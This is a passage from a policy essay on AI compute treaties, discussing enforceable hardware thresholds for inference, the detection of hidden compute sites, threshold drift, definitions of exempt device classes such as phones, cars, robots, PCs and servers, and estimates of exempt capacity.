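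Their figure of 10,000 rests on one piece of open research, and they say that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. More important for an exemption, they considered only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. A warehouse full of gaming PCs would need power and cooling too, so much of what they say about detection should still apply. Their confidence about tracking new chips doesn't extend to gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone.

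In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) is much more optimistic about detecting small sites, at least in the United States. He calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households. That practically rules out a private house. A business with its own meter would stand out because AI chips running continuously use as much power at night as by day. In one sample of measured buildings with high average loads, under 1% used power that evenly.

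There is a good precedent for this kind of search in British Columbia, where the electricity company compared the electricity entering local lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s. The company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

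The owner could instead hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 US sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster. He thinks random inspections would still detect secret training, because a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such clusters to finish in two years. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the clusters within those two years. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

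That calculation depends on the evader needing many sites, as large training runs do. Inference doesn't, because a single site with 16 H100s can run a model. On Parshall's figures, inspectors would have to carry out about 110,000 inspections a year to have a 95% chance of finding one such site among 235,000 within two years.

Parshall also assumes that data from the grid is trustworthy and that no one uses private generators, and newer chips will make his method less effective. One server with eight B200s is faster than 16 H100s and needs only about 18 kilowatts with cooling. Nvidia's DGX Station, a desktop machine rated at 1,600 watts, is more than twice as fast as an H100. It would roughly double an average home's electricity use, or somewhat more than double it with cooling. When Sacramento's utility looked for cannabis growers, it flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.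 An ordinary home with one DGX Station would probably stay below that.

The lowest enforceable threshold depends on who is looking. A foreign government relying on satellites can expect to find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With the cooperation of utilities and domestic inspectors, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents might be enforceable, though not against a single well-hidden site. Nobody has shown how to find a site with only one or two H100-equivalents.

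### What could do serious harm

The threshold also has to be low enough that the hardware below it can't be used to do serious harm, but nobody can calculate that level. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for inference alone to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is now out of date for closed models, and probably for models anyone can download.

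*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months on a general index of ability, and 4.4 months on the length of task that models can complete. The gap is wider in hacking, one of the clearest dangers. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, performed as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. By any of these measures, people can now download models as good as the best closed ones from some point in 2026, which are newer than any that Scher and colleagues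 were judging.

People need suitable hardware to run an open-weight model. According to *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI on personal devices, a $599 graphics card or a $999 desktop can run models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Machines costing between $2,000 and $9,000 can run models of about 120 billion. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, and the eight DGX Sparks that Ha and colleagues simulated, which together cost about $37,600, could run one of them. Someone who can spend that much would lag behind the frontier by little more than the three to seven months it takes for a comparable open-weight model to appear.

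The lag is longer for a single consumer machine. A DGX Spark can hold at most 227 billion parameters at 4 bits, so the largest open-weight models are four to seven times too big for it. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as the computation needed for training has, a model that fits on the Spark could match today's largest open-weight models in under two years. This is a rough estimate. Distillation could shorten the lag, while abilities that depend on storing many facts might take longer to fit into a small model.

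Whether a threshold can be both low enough and enforceable depends on which harm the drafters fear. If a single copy of a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, no speed threshold will work, because eight Sparks together match the speed of one H100 and inspectors cannot find them. If the harm requires thousands of copies working together, a threshold could help. At full speed, each H100-equivalent could run at most about 300 copies of Kimi K2.5, so a million copies would need more than 3,000 H100s. Domestic inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large, and satellites might also detect it.

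An inference limit is therefore much better suited to controlling large-scale use of AI than to preventing access to a dangerous model. To prevent access, governments would have to stop developers from training or releasing the model.

### How a fixed number drifts

Even a well-chosen number gets worse with time, because chips and algorithms both improve.

Parshall gives two sets of growth rates for estimating how fast this happens. At present, the computing speed that a dollar buys grows by 37% a year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Rahman assumed that under a treaty restricting research and chip production, annual growth would fall to 6% for computing speed per dollar and 50% for algorithmic efficiency. Over five years, algorithmic efficiency would rise by a factor of 243 at today's rate (3^5) but only 7.6 under the treaty (1.5^5). Computing speed per dollar would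 rise by a factor of 4.8 at today's rate and 1.3 under the treaty.

| | Now | In five years at today's rates | In five years under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 16 H100-equivalents | $500,000 | $104,000 | $374,000 |
| Computing power that would match them using today's algorithms | 16 H100s | 3,900 H100s | 120 H100s |
| Threshold that would keep the exempt capability constant | 16 H100s | 0.07 H100s | 2.1 H100s |
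| Speed of a $4,700 desktop | 0.13 H100s | 0.6 H100s | 0.17 H100s |

At today's rates of progress, a threshold left at 16 would allow as much capability after five years as a threshold of 3,900 would now. To keep the exempt capability constant, governments would have to lower the threshold over those five years to about half the speed of a current DGX Spark, or the combined speed of nine current flagship phones.

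The same figures give a rough date at which a single desktop could do what 16 H100s can do today. It comes when the falling threshold meets the rising speed of the desktop:

16 ÷ 3^t = 0.126 × 1.37^t

A drafter who wanted to keep the original level of protection would have to regulate individual desktops after about three and a half years, or after a little over ten years with the treaty's growth rates of 1.5 and 1.06.

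The estimate is more reliable for training than for inference, because the algorithmic rates apply to the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The desktop would also need enough memory. Aguirre quotes a slower rate of 2.5 times a year, from image recognition, but that would delay the date by only about six months.

### Fixed, indexed and reviewed thresholds

A fixed threshold is predictable, so manufacturers can design products to stay under it, and no government has to trust another to calculate a new one. The EU's threshold for training is close to fixed, since the law lets officials update it but provides no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the number stays the same while the computation used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold tenfold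 and reviewing it regularly.

Drafters could instead index the threshold so that it changes automatically each year, but faster hardware is a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Keeping ordinary computers exempt would mean raising the threshold by 37% a year, in line with the speed that consumers can buy. After five years at today's rates, an exempt cluster could do nearly 1,200 times as much. Keeping the exempt capability constant would mean cutting the threshold by two-thirds a year, which would soon make ordinary desktops subject to the treaty.

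Indexing the threshold to algorithmic progress also requires a measure that rival governments would accept. Chipmakers list chip speeds on specification sheets, but researchers have to estimate algorithmic progress, and their estimates depend on which models and tests they choose. Progress can also come in jumps, which a formula based on the average rate would miss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

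Reviewing the threshold can help with such surprises if the reviewers are able to change it. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change the cluster size that requires registration if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A deadlock would therefore restore the old threshold, so either government could prevent a tighter one from lasting. Aguirre's international agency could also lower its limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

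A threshold is easy to raise, as the United States found with its export limits on supercomputers, but much harder to lower once people own the machines. That is a reason to start with a low threshold and raise it later. Cutting the threshold from 16 to eight would make some laboratories and small companies register hardware they had bought legally. Cutting it to 0.07 would do the same to anyone with a fast desktop, and governments have no list of those people. A review can change the rules for new products, but it can't easily remove an exemption for products already sold.

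Review seems the best of these options, provided that the treaty specifies what happens when the reviewers disagree. For example, the exemption for new models of device could expire every two or three years unless governments agreed to renew it. If they could not agree, new models would be subject to the limits, which is the more cautious outcome. Devices already in use would stay exempt.

### Can a hardware threshold last?

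Aguirre thinks consumer hardware can stay outside the limit. A few companies make the chips used for advanced AI, which are much more powerful than those in consumer products, so he expects most computer buyers would barely notice the rules. This is true of every number in the table above except perhaps the lowest. But he wants the caps mainly to gain time, and he says the gap in power may not last. If the trends he cites continue, AI and consumer chips could overlap significantly, and he writes that a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

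In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to exempt consumer computers but are not sure that this will be possible. They say the exemption could end if sufficiently advanced models spread or if dangerous activities come to need much less computation. Governments might then limit sales of personal computers and gaming cards or require monitoring on some of them. The paper puts this among the least developed measures it lists, those without even a working prototype. All three also worked on the MIRI agreement, which later that year rejected monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable. The two positions are compatible if one reads the paper as a warning that such measures might become necessary and the agreement as a reason to act before they do.

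The conditions Barnett and colleagues set for controls on consumer hardware are already partly met. Open-weight models have spread widely and are only months behind the best closed ones, but it is unclear whether they are "sufficiently advanced" to justify the controls. Barnett and colleagues do not say how to decide this. An exemption clause could specify it, for example by requiring a review if a model that runs on an exempt device passes named tests of hacking or biological knowledge.

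The most pessimistic view is that any hardware threshold will fail, because the computation needed for dangerous abilities will eventually be available to everyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it problematic to assume that a fixed threshold will remain a useful boundary as the field advances. Even supporters of hardware controls accept much of this argument. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to force the threshold down and faster hardware to make it harder to enforce. Aguirre allows that the amount of computation might become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate what models can do or the risks they pose. MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) list the viability of controls on computing power as an open question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

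The pessimists are probably right about the long run. At today's rates of progress, the calculation above gives a threshold of 16 less than four years before a desktop computer can do the same work, which might not be long enough to negotiate a treaty and put it into force. A threshold could still be useful, because under Rahman's treaty rates it would last about ten years. Slower progress in algorithms alone would extend the period to nearly seven years, while slower progress in chips alone would extend it to only a little over four. The life of a hardware exemption therefore depends mainly on whether governments can restrain research, which is the part of MIRI's plan that Scher and colleagues call controversial. Even if they can, one more invention as important as the transformer would take about four years off the ten.

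## Defining the exempt classes of device

A numerical threshold may last only a few years, so a drafter might prefer to name the exempt products. Everybody knows what a phone or a car is, and those words will still make sense when 16 H100s have become a trivial amount of computing power. Borderline products are harder to classify. A customs officer has to tell a personal computer from a server in a similar case, and a robot's computer from the same circuit board in its own box. The officer could go by the use the maker sells the product for, what the owner does with it, or how it is built. US officials have tried all three approaches on AI chips since 2022, and their treatment of gaming cards is the best evidence of how well such definitions work.

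### Purpose, use and construction

An official can apply a definition based on purpose by reading the maker's data sheet and advertising. This takes little work and can happen before anyone buys the product. But a maker can describe the same chip in different ways. Nvidia's L4 is a server card and its GeForce RTX 4070 Ti is a gaming card, yet both use the same chip design, and the gaming card is about a third faster by Nvidia's published speeds. At those speeds, the US rules on sales to China put the L4 in the most restricted category and exempt the 4070 Ti.

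A definition based on use depends on what the owner does with the device. A recent example that directly concerns inference is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, which requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the models that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To check a claim to this exemption, somebody has to keep monitoring what the data centre is running. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, call such checks "structurally very difficult" inside China, partly because shell companies can hide who is using the chips.

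Rules about use do have one advantage, in that they can still apply to a device after its sale. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November licence requirement also applies when an owner switches from a permitted use to a restricted one, even if the owner had no part in the original export.

It is easier to classify a device by what the whole product does than by how its owner is currently using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2023 rule that its controls on AI computers cover only general-purpose machines. It does not classify a DNA sequencer or a network security appliance as a computer, even if it contains a restricted chip. When a company asked for similar treatment for ordinary computers containing a single restricted chip, the bureau refused because people could then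 evade the chip controls by shipping chips inside computers. A treaty could treat a car the way the bureau treats a DNA sequencer. The obvious way to abuse such an exemption is to buy an exempt product and remove the chip.

Physical features are the easiest to verify. One laboratory test can cover a whole product line if the maker doesn't alter the product later. Exporters who want the easier review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. Soldered memory fixes the maximum size of model that a device can hold. A small battery and the lack of a fan limit how long it can work at full speed. Locked software, which runs only programs that the maker has approved, stops the owner from installing a model. But a workshop can replace soldered memory, anyone can point a fan at a phone, and a software lock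 doesn't restrict the maker.

Slow networking is a poor criterion for exempting devices from limits on inference. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on exempting hardware that could not join a large training cluster. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips with fast connections to each other, but able to send or receive no more than 1 GB/s outside the group. This limit would seriously hinder training a large model across many groups. But 256 H100s running Kimi K2.5 at full speed could generate about 4 million tokens a second, and at a few bytes per token, sending that text would use only about 2% of the permitted bandwidth.

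A January 2025 rule for chip factories and packaging companies contains a better physical test. These companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, one way is to show that the finished chip has no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than a set number of transistors. That number rises on a schedule set in advance, from 35 billion for exports in 2027 to 40 billion for exports from 2029.

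Apple's 2023 phone chip has 19 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion and its RTX 4090 gaming chip has about 76 billion. The M3 Ultra in Apple's Mac Studio desktop has 184 billion. A limit based on transistor count would cover this desktop, which can hold very large models but computes too slowly to reach most speed thresholds. The count is also hard to fake, because the manufacturer knows how large a chip it is making.

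Energy-efficiency rules offer a model for defining devices by both purpose and hardware. ITI, a trade association for computer makers, proposed that the Energy Star programme adopt California's definition of a workstation. Under that definition, the machine must be for computation-heavy work such as graphics, software development or science. It must also have error-correcting memory, not support running its processors beyond their makers' limits, and meet at least two further criteria. An inspector could confirm the memory in minutes. The list of uses excludes almost nothing, so whether a machine qualifies depends mainly on its hardware.

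### Gaming cards and the US export rules

The first US thresholds, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in October 2022, restricted a chip only if its speed was at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connections cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed, with the H100's full arithmetic speed and less than half its connection speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Slower connections matter even less for inference, which needs little communication between chips.

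In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is in the most restricted category if its density is at least 5.92, and the L4 is restricted under this rule. A designer can lower the density by making the chip larger, so the area needs careful definition. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) tells companies to include memory that is part of the logic chip, to exclude stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and to count every layer when logic chips are stacked.

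Nvidia also designed its H20 chip to fit the new limits. The H20's TPP was 2,368, about 15% of an H100's and just below the 2,400 at which the next tier began for a chip of its density. But it had more memory than the standard H100 (96 GB compared with 80 GB) and could read it faster (4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s), so it was very good for generating text despite being mediocre for training. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 or any chip with similar bandwidth, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

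Gaming cards would have been caught too if the 2023 rule had gone by speed and density alone. The bureau therefore added an exclusion for chips that makers do not design or market for data centres. For exports to China, the rule works like this:

| | TPP below 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed or marketed for data centres | Exempt | The exporter notifies the bureau, which can insist on a licence |
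| Designed or marketed for data centres | Exempt, notification or licence, depending on speed and density | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |

Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it was slightly too fast for the full exemption. It could still qualify for the notification procedure, but that suits a company buying a batch of chips much better than a shop. The exporter sends a data sheet showing whether the card is for data centres or consumers, along with the quantity, price and expected use, and waits up to 25 days. Each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision depends partly on who is buying and how many.

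Nvidia instead made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which went on sale around the end of 2023. It has 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,707. Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in games. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, and its Chinese version, the 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750. The 5090 D at first kept all 32 GB of memory and the full bandwidth, which the rule did not measure.

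These cards comply with the rule. A maker that knows the threshold will design products to reach it, so a drafter should assume that exempt products will run at the highest speed the exemption allows. The rule had little effect on the RTX 4090 D because the threshold was only 10% below the speed of the product it was meant to stop.

Refitted cards are a more serious problem for a definition based on purpose. The RTX 4090 has a cooler three slots thick, which makes it awkward to pack into a server, and Nvidia left out the fast connector that linked earlier cards. In late 2023, press reports described Chinese workshops removing the chips and memory from RTX 4090s and mounting them on new boards with slim coolers suited to servers. Later conversions doubled the memory from 24 GB to 48 GB. Workshops could replace the features that had kept the card in a gaming PC because they were on the circuit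 board, and the card kept its speed because the chip was unchanged. A physical definition should therefore rely on what is inside the chip's package wherever possible.

Since the end of 2017, the licence for Nvidia's GeForce gaming-card drivers has prohibited "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. Nvidia had a commercial reason to prohibit it, because its data-centre cards cost several times as much. The term restrains only people who accept the licence and fear a lawsuit, so it is unlikely to deter a workshop that is already evading export controls. It is still a useful precedent for a treaty, because a maker could put a similar term in the licence for every exempt product and would have its own reasons to enforce it.

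No one has settled what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" means. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public to help define it more precisely. The law firm Akin Gump complained in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, its note on the April 2024 corrections, that officials still had not explained it. The phrase also appears in the notification exception, in the Bureau's *Part 740*.

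Officials have since added other tests. Under the January 2025 rule, factories must presume that an advanced chip is for data centres, and the November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in certain countries. The November 2026 rule also takes actual data centres into account, as well as marketing. The licence requirement for serving Chinese companies begins at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster.

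The new control covers only chips on the restricted list. The 2023 exclusion keeps the RTX 4090 D off that list, so a data centre could hold any number of them without reaching 12 million. A treaty that exempts gaming cards should end the exemption for any card installed in a data centre.

### What counts as an AI chip

MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, addresses the same problem by defining "AI chips" as specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations". These include graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs). The definition may also include hardware designed for other uses that can be effectively repurposed. The draft leaves the precise wording to an unwritten annex.

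Read literally, this covers every recent flagship phone and most new laptops, because they contain an NPU, and nearly every personal computer, because it has a graphics processor of some kind. The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents keeps a single phone from needing registration, but other rules that refer to AI chips, such as controls on their manufacture, would still cover the chips in these devices unless the annex exempted them.

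Ordinary server processors are another difficulty. Cisco's *AI Performance* describes Intel's Xeon chips as having an AI accelerator in every core. Intel rates the accelerator at 2,048 8-bit operations per core per clock cycle. A 64-core processor running at 2 GHz would therefore have a TPP of about 2,100, slightly more than a DGX Spark. Intel designed the processor primarily for general computing, so it falls outside the first half of MIRI's definition, but the wording about repurposing could still cover it.

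In an online discussion of the book, one of the drafters expected desktop machines marketed for AI to count as AI chips, since many come within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures. The drafter described these opinions as weak and said the treaty leaves such questions largely to its technical body. A critic had objected that the book compared the H100 with ordinary consumer processors, although owners of gaming cards would be affected first. The drafter partly agreed, but thought the comparison with average computers still mattered for judging the cost of a treaty, because a ban on the fastest gaming cards would be tolerable and one on laptops would be very costly or impossible.

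This seems the right place to compromise, and the critic appears to be right about how close gaming cards are to data-centre chips. An RTX 5090 has more than 40% of an H100's TPP. Newer data-centre chips have pulled further ahead. According to preliminary figures from the server maker Gigabyte, a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips performs 1,260 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations a second. That gives each chip a TPP of 140,000, about 21 times that of an RTX 5090. The H100 was only three times as fast as the RTX 4090, so it is easier now than in 2022 to draw a line between the latest gaming and data-centre chips. But a gaming card is no less capable than before, and an inference limit concerns what people can run on it.

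A treaty could define every chip above a certain speed or memory as an AI chip and then list exempt products, which would avoid disputes over purpose. The maker would have to show that a product belongs on the list, as factories do under the January 2025 rule.

### The five classes compared

The table gives typical or leading products in each class, using the makers' published figures. The TPP values are calculated from dense speeds where makers give them.

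| Class | Example | TPP | Memory for AI | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Recent flagship, including its NPU | about 400 | 12–24 GB | a few watts sustained |
| Vehicle | Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor | about 4,000 | 64 GB | up to a few hundred watts |
| Robot | Nvidia Jetson Thor | about 4,100 | 128 GB | 40–130 W |
| Laptop | Minimum for Microsoft's Copilot+ label | 320 | 16 GB | 15–45 W |
| Gaming desktop | RTX 5090 card | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 575 W |
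| AI desktop | Nvidia DGX Spark | 2,000 | 128 GB | 240 W |
| Small server | One 64-core processor and one L4 card | about 4,000 | 24 GB on the card, plus server memory | about 500 W |

Phones and ordinary laptops are about a tenth as fast as most of the other devices. No speed threshold would separate a robot from a small server, and a gaming desktop is faster than either.

### Phones

The TPP of 120 given earlier for a phone counted only its graphics processor. Apple rated the NPU in its 2023 phone chip at 35 trillion operations a second, which is a TPP of 280 if those are 8-bit operations. The US formula requires adding the two, which gives about 400. A phone's rating would therefore more than triple if the treaty counted NPUs.

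Phones have already needed an exception to one speed threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a lightly controlled category that the October 2022 rule created below its main limit, starting at only 8 trillion operations a second. A phone whose NPU performs 35 trillion operations a second is more than four times as fast. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security made chips and computers in this category eligible for an existing exception for consumer communication devices. A threshold low enough to include phones causes much less trouble if a separate exemption names them.

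A phone is easy to recognise by its construction. It has a battery, soldered memory, a radio for mobile networks and a unique 15-digit number that identifies it to them. It has no fan, so it slows down after a few minutes of heavy work. Somebody could remove the circuit boards from phones and put them on a rack, as researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia did with old phones in 2025, replacing the batteries with an external power supply. But the work is slow, and each board provides very little computing power.

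The exemption is more likely to fail through software than through hardware. An app could pay owners to let their phones run a model overnight while charging, and those phones would still meet any physical definition of a phone. Apple and Google can remove such an app from their stores, so a rule could require them to do so.

### Vehicles

Tesla's 2019 driving computer performs 144 trillion operations a second, a TPP of roughly 1,150, on about 72 watts. Nvidia's current DRIVE AGX Thor is more than three times as fast. The table's figure for Thor assumes that Nvidia's advertised speed is for sparse computation, as it is for the robot version of the chip. If the speed is for dense computation, the TPP is about 8,000.

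Cars are the easiest class to track. Each has an identification number and appears in a government register, and many countries require official approval of new models before they are sold. A car's computer depends on the car's power supply and cooling, and it runs only the manufacturer's software. A treaty could exempt the computer while it stays in a registered vehicle. Spare parts and computers from scrapped cars would need a separate rule, perhaps requiring the software to stop working outside the car.

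The manufacturer is a bigger risk than the owner. Elon Musk suggested on an October 2025 investor call that Tesla could use its parked cars as "a giant distributed inference fleet". He imagined each car carrying about a kilowatt of AI hardware, with the power supply and cooling already paid for. Eight hours of this would use 8 kWh, about a tenth of a typical electric car's battery, so most owners would want to leave the car plugged in.

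A car maker could use its fleet to run AI inference for outside customers without altering the cars. Tesla controls the software on its vehicles, so owners can't install a language model, but Tesla can send one to every compatible vehicle in an update. A physical definition can't prevent this, because the cars would be ordinary cars. The exemption would have to cover only computation for driving, safety and the people in the vehicle. Limits on use are normally hard to check, but there are only a few dozen large car makers, and their engineers would know about a fleet-wide service. The total capacity of such a fleet could be large enough to justify this restriction.

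### Robots

Robots use much the same chips as cars but don't require the same paperwork. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid and industrial robots, has the same memory capacity (128 GB) and bandwidth as a DGX Spark and about twice the TPP. Nvidia launched it in 2025 as a $3,499 development kit that worked without a robot, so someone could buy one just to run language models.

A treaty could exempt robots and still count modules sold on their own, but robots are hard to define. A factory arm and a walking humanoid are clear cases, but a box with a camera on a motorised stand is not. Adding a motor to qualify for the exemption would cost almost nothing. Governments keep no register of robots comparable to the one for cars. The useful physical features for a definition would be a battery or power supply that also drives the robot's motors, and a computer that will not run without those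 motors. Makers currently have no reason to build such a computer, because engineers want to test it on a bench.

For now, a robot exemption could depend only on what the maker says the product is for. A safer rule would give robots no separate class and exempt their computers up to the same speed and memory as a personal computer. Makers could apply for approval of particular robot models that need more.

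### Personal computers

Most laptops fall well within an exemption. Microsoft's Copilot+ label requires an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second and at least 16 GB of memory. A machine at that minimum could hold only a small model. Many laptops have soldered memory, which fixes their capacity at sale, and their thin cases limit the power they can use.

Desktops are much less uniform. The owner of a standard PC can add graphics cards after the sale. If the treaty exempts "a personal computer", the exemption would cover a machine with four RTX 5090s, which has a combined TPP of nearly 27,000, or 1.7 times that of an H100. The exemption should therefore set a maximum for the whole machine as well as for each card. Manufacturers can keep each card under its limit, but only the owner can keep the machine under its limit, and nobody would normally check whether the owner had done so.

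Desktop machines for AI work are the clearest case of a conflict between purpose and construction. The DGX Spark is small, runs on a 240-watt power supply and sits on a desk like any other PC, but Nvidia advertises it as an AI supercomputer. A purpose test would class it as AI hardware, as MIRI's drafter expected, though Nvidia could market the same machine for video editing instead. A memory threshold would be more reliable, since the Spark's 128 GB is far more than most people need and Nvidia can't alter it without changing what the machine can do.

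Marketing is a weak guide to which devices should be exempt, as Apple's Mac Studio shows. Apple sells it mainly to people who work with video, music and software, so a rule that exempted everything not marketed for AI would treat it as a home computer. But the version launched in 2025 offered up to 512 GB of memory that the graphics processor could read at 819 GB/s. That is six times the memory of an H100, with well under a tenth of the H100's TPP. Two Mac Studios with that much memory can hold Kimi K2.5.

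Makers now sell such machines with the means to connect them. The DGX Spark has a 200-gigabit network port, and Nvidia says two linked Sparks can run models of up to 405 billion parameters. In late 2025 Apple added software that lets Macs joined by Thunderbolt cables read one another's memory directly, which makes dividing a large model among them much more practical. Testers soon ran trillion-parameter models on four linked Mac Studios. None of the owners had to modify or misdescribe a device, and each machine would still pass any test for a personal computer.

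It would be better to count linked desktops together, under a separate rule, than to ban fast ports. The Thunderbolt port that links them also connects screens and storage drives, and video editors need its speed.

### Small servers

Small servers are the hardest class to defend, because an office server has to run all day, connect to many users and fit into a rack with others, just as a data-centre server does. Error-correcting memory helps to identify a workstation, but it would not distinguish small servers from large ones, which also have it. The only inherent physical difference is an office server's modest size, and anyone can make up for that by buying more of them.

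Defining the exempt classes by purpose works no better. Supermicro, a server maker, advertises its compact machines for "AI Inferencing at the Edge", meaning in shops, factories and other places away from data centres. A test like the American one, based on whether a product is meant for data centres, would exempt these machines even though Supermicro sells them to run AI models. If the test were instead whether a product is meant for AI, they would lose the exemption, and a clinic would have to register the machine it uses to read X-rays.

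The exemptions would most likely fail through ordinary purchases. A company could buy a hundred small servers, put them in one room and have a data centre made entirely of exempt products. It would not need to disguise anything, as it would with gaming cards, because the servers already fit the racks. An exemption for small servers should therefore apply to each site or owner, up to a maximum total, rather than to the server as a product.

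### Where physical definitions are enough

Officials can define phones and ordinary laptops by their physical characteristics. The definition of a phone could require a battery, a mobile radio and soldered memory of no more than, say, 32 GB. For laptops, limits on speed and memory would be mostly sufficient. Officials could then classify devices regardless of marketing, but would need to review the numerical limits periodically.

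Vehicles need a physical definition for their owners and a rule on use for their manufacturers. The rule on use is acceptable because there are few manufacturers to monitor. Desktops can be exempt if the whole machine stays within a maximum speed and memory, but those limits would probably exclude the RTX 5090, the DGX Spark and the largest Mac Studio from the exemption. That would annoy many gamers and programmers, and a drafter might decide to exempt the RTX 5090 to keep their support. The exemption would then cover a product that has two-fifths of an H100's speed and that workshops already know how to refit.

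Robots and small servers differ from other AI hardware mainly in their intended use. A maker's declaration is weak evidence of that use, as the gaming-card rules have shown, and it doesn't cover what a second owner does with the device. A general threshold would therefore be better than a separate exemption for either class. The treaty would not have to define a robot, and a small business would lose little if the threshold for a site were high enough to allow a few servers.

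## How much capacity exempt devices hold and what pooling can do

On paper, exempt devices together hold about as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world's data centres. One person trying to evade the limits could pool very little of it, and most of what they could pool can run only small models. The exceptions are machines that the evader buys outright and devices whose maker controls the software.

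### The exempt pool on paper

Nobody publishes a count of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers only specialised data-centre chips. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards and its chips for self-driving cars. A drafter therefore has to multiply the number of devices by a typical speed. For phones that do 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the calculation is:

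40 × 8 = 320 TPP; 320 ÷ 15,840 = 0.02 H100-equivalents; 0.02 × 1 billion phones = 20 million H100-equivalents

People use roughly 4.5 billion smartphones, perhaps a billion of them as fast as this example, and buy about 1.2 billion a year. Microsoft says Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion devices, so with Macs there are about 1.5 billion personal computers. Perhaps 200 million of them have a gaming card. Sony had sold about 84 million PlayStation 5s by September 2025, and later sales and Microsoft's Xbox bring the current generation of consoles to about 120 million. Tesla has delivered around nine million cars since it introduced its own driving computer in 2019, and other makers, mostly Chinese, may have sold as many with similar hardware.

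| Class | Devices in use | Typical TPP | H100-equivalents on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent high-end phones | 1 billion | 320 | 20 million |
| Other smartphones | 3.5 billion | 40 | 9 million |
| Gaming PCs | 200 million | 800 | 10 million |
| Other personal computers | 1.3 billion | 80 | 7 million |
| Current consoles | 120 million | 350 | 3 million |
| Cars with fast driving computers | 20 million | 1,150 | 1.5 million |
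| Total | | | about 50 million |

These are rough figures, and any row could be wrong by a factor of two. The speeds of older phones and ordinary PCs are the least certain, because those devices vary widely.

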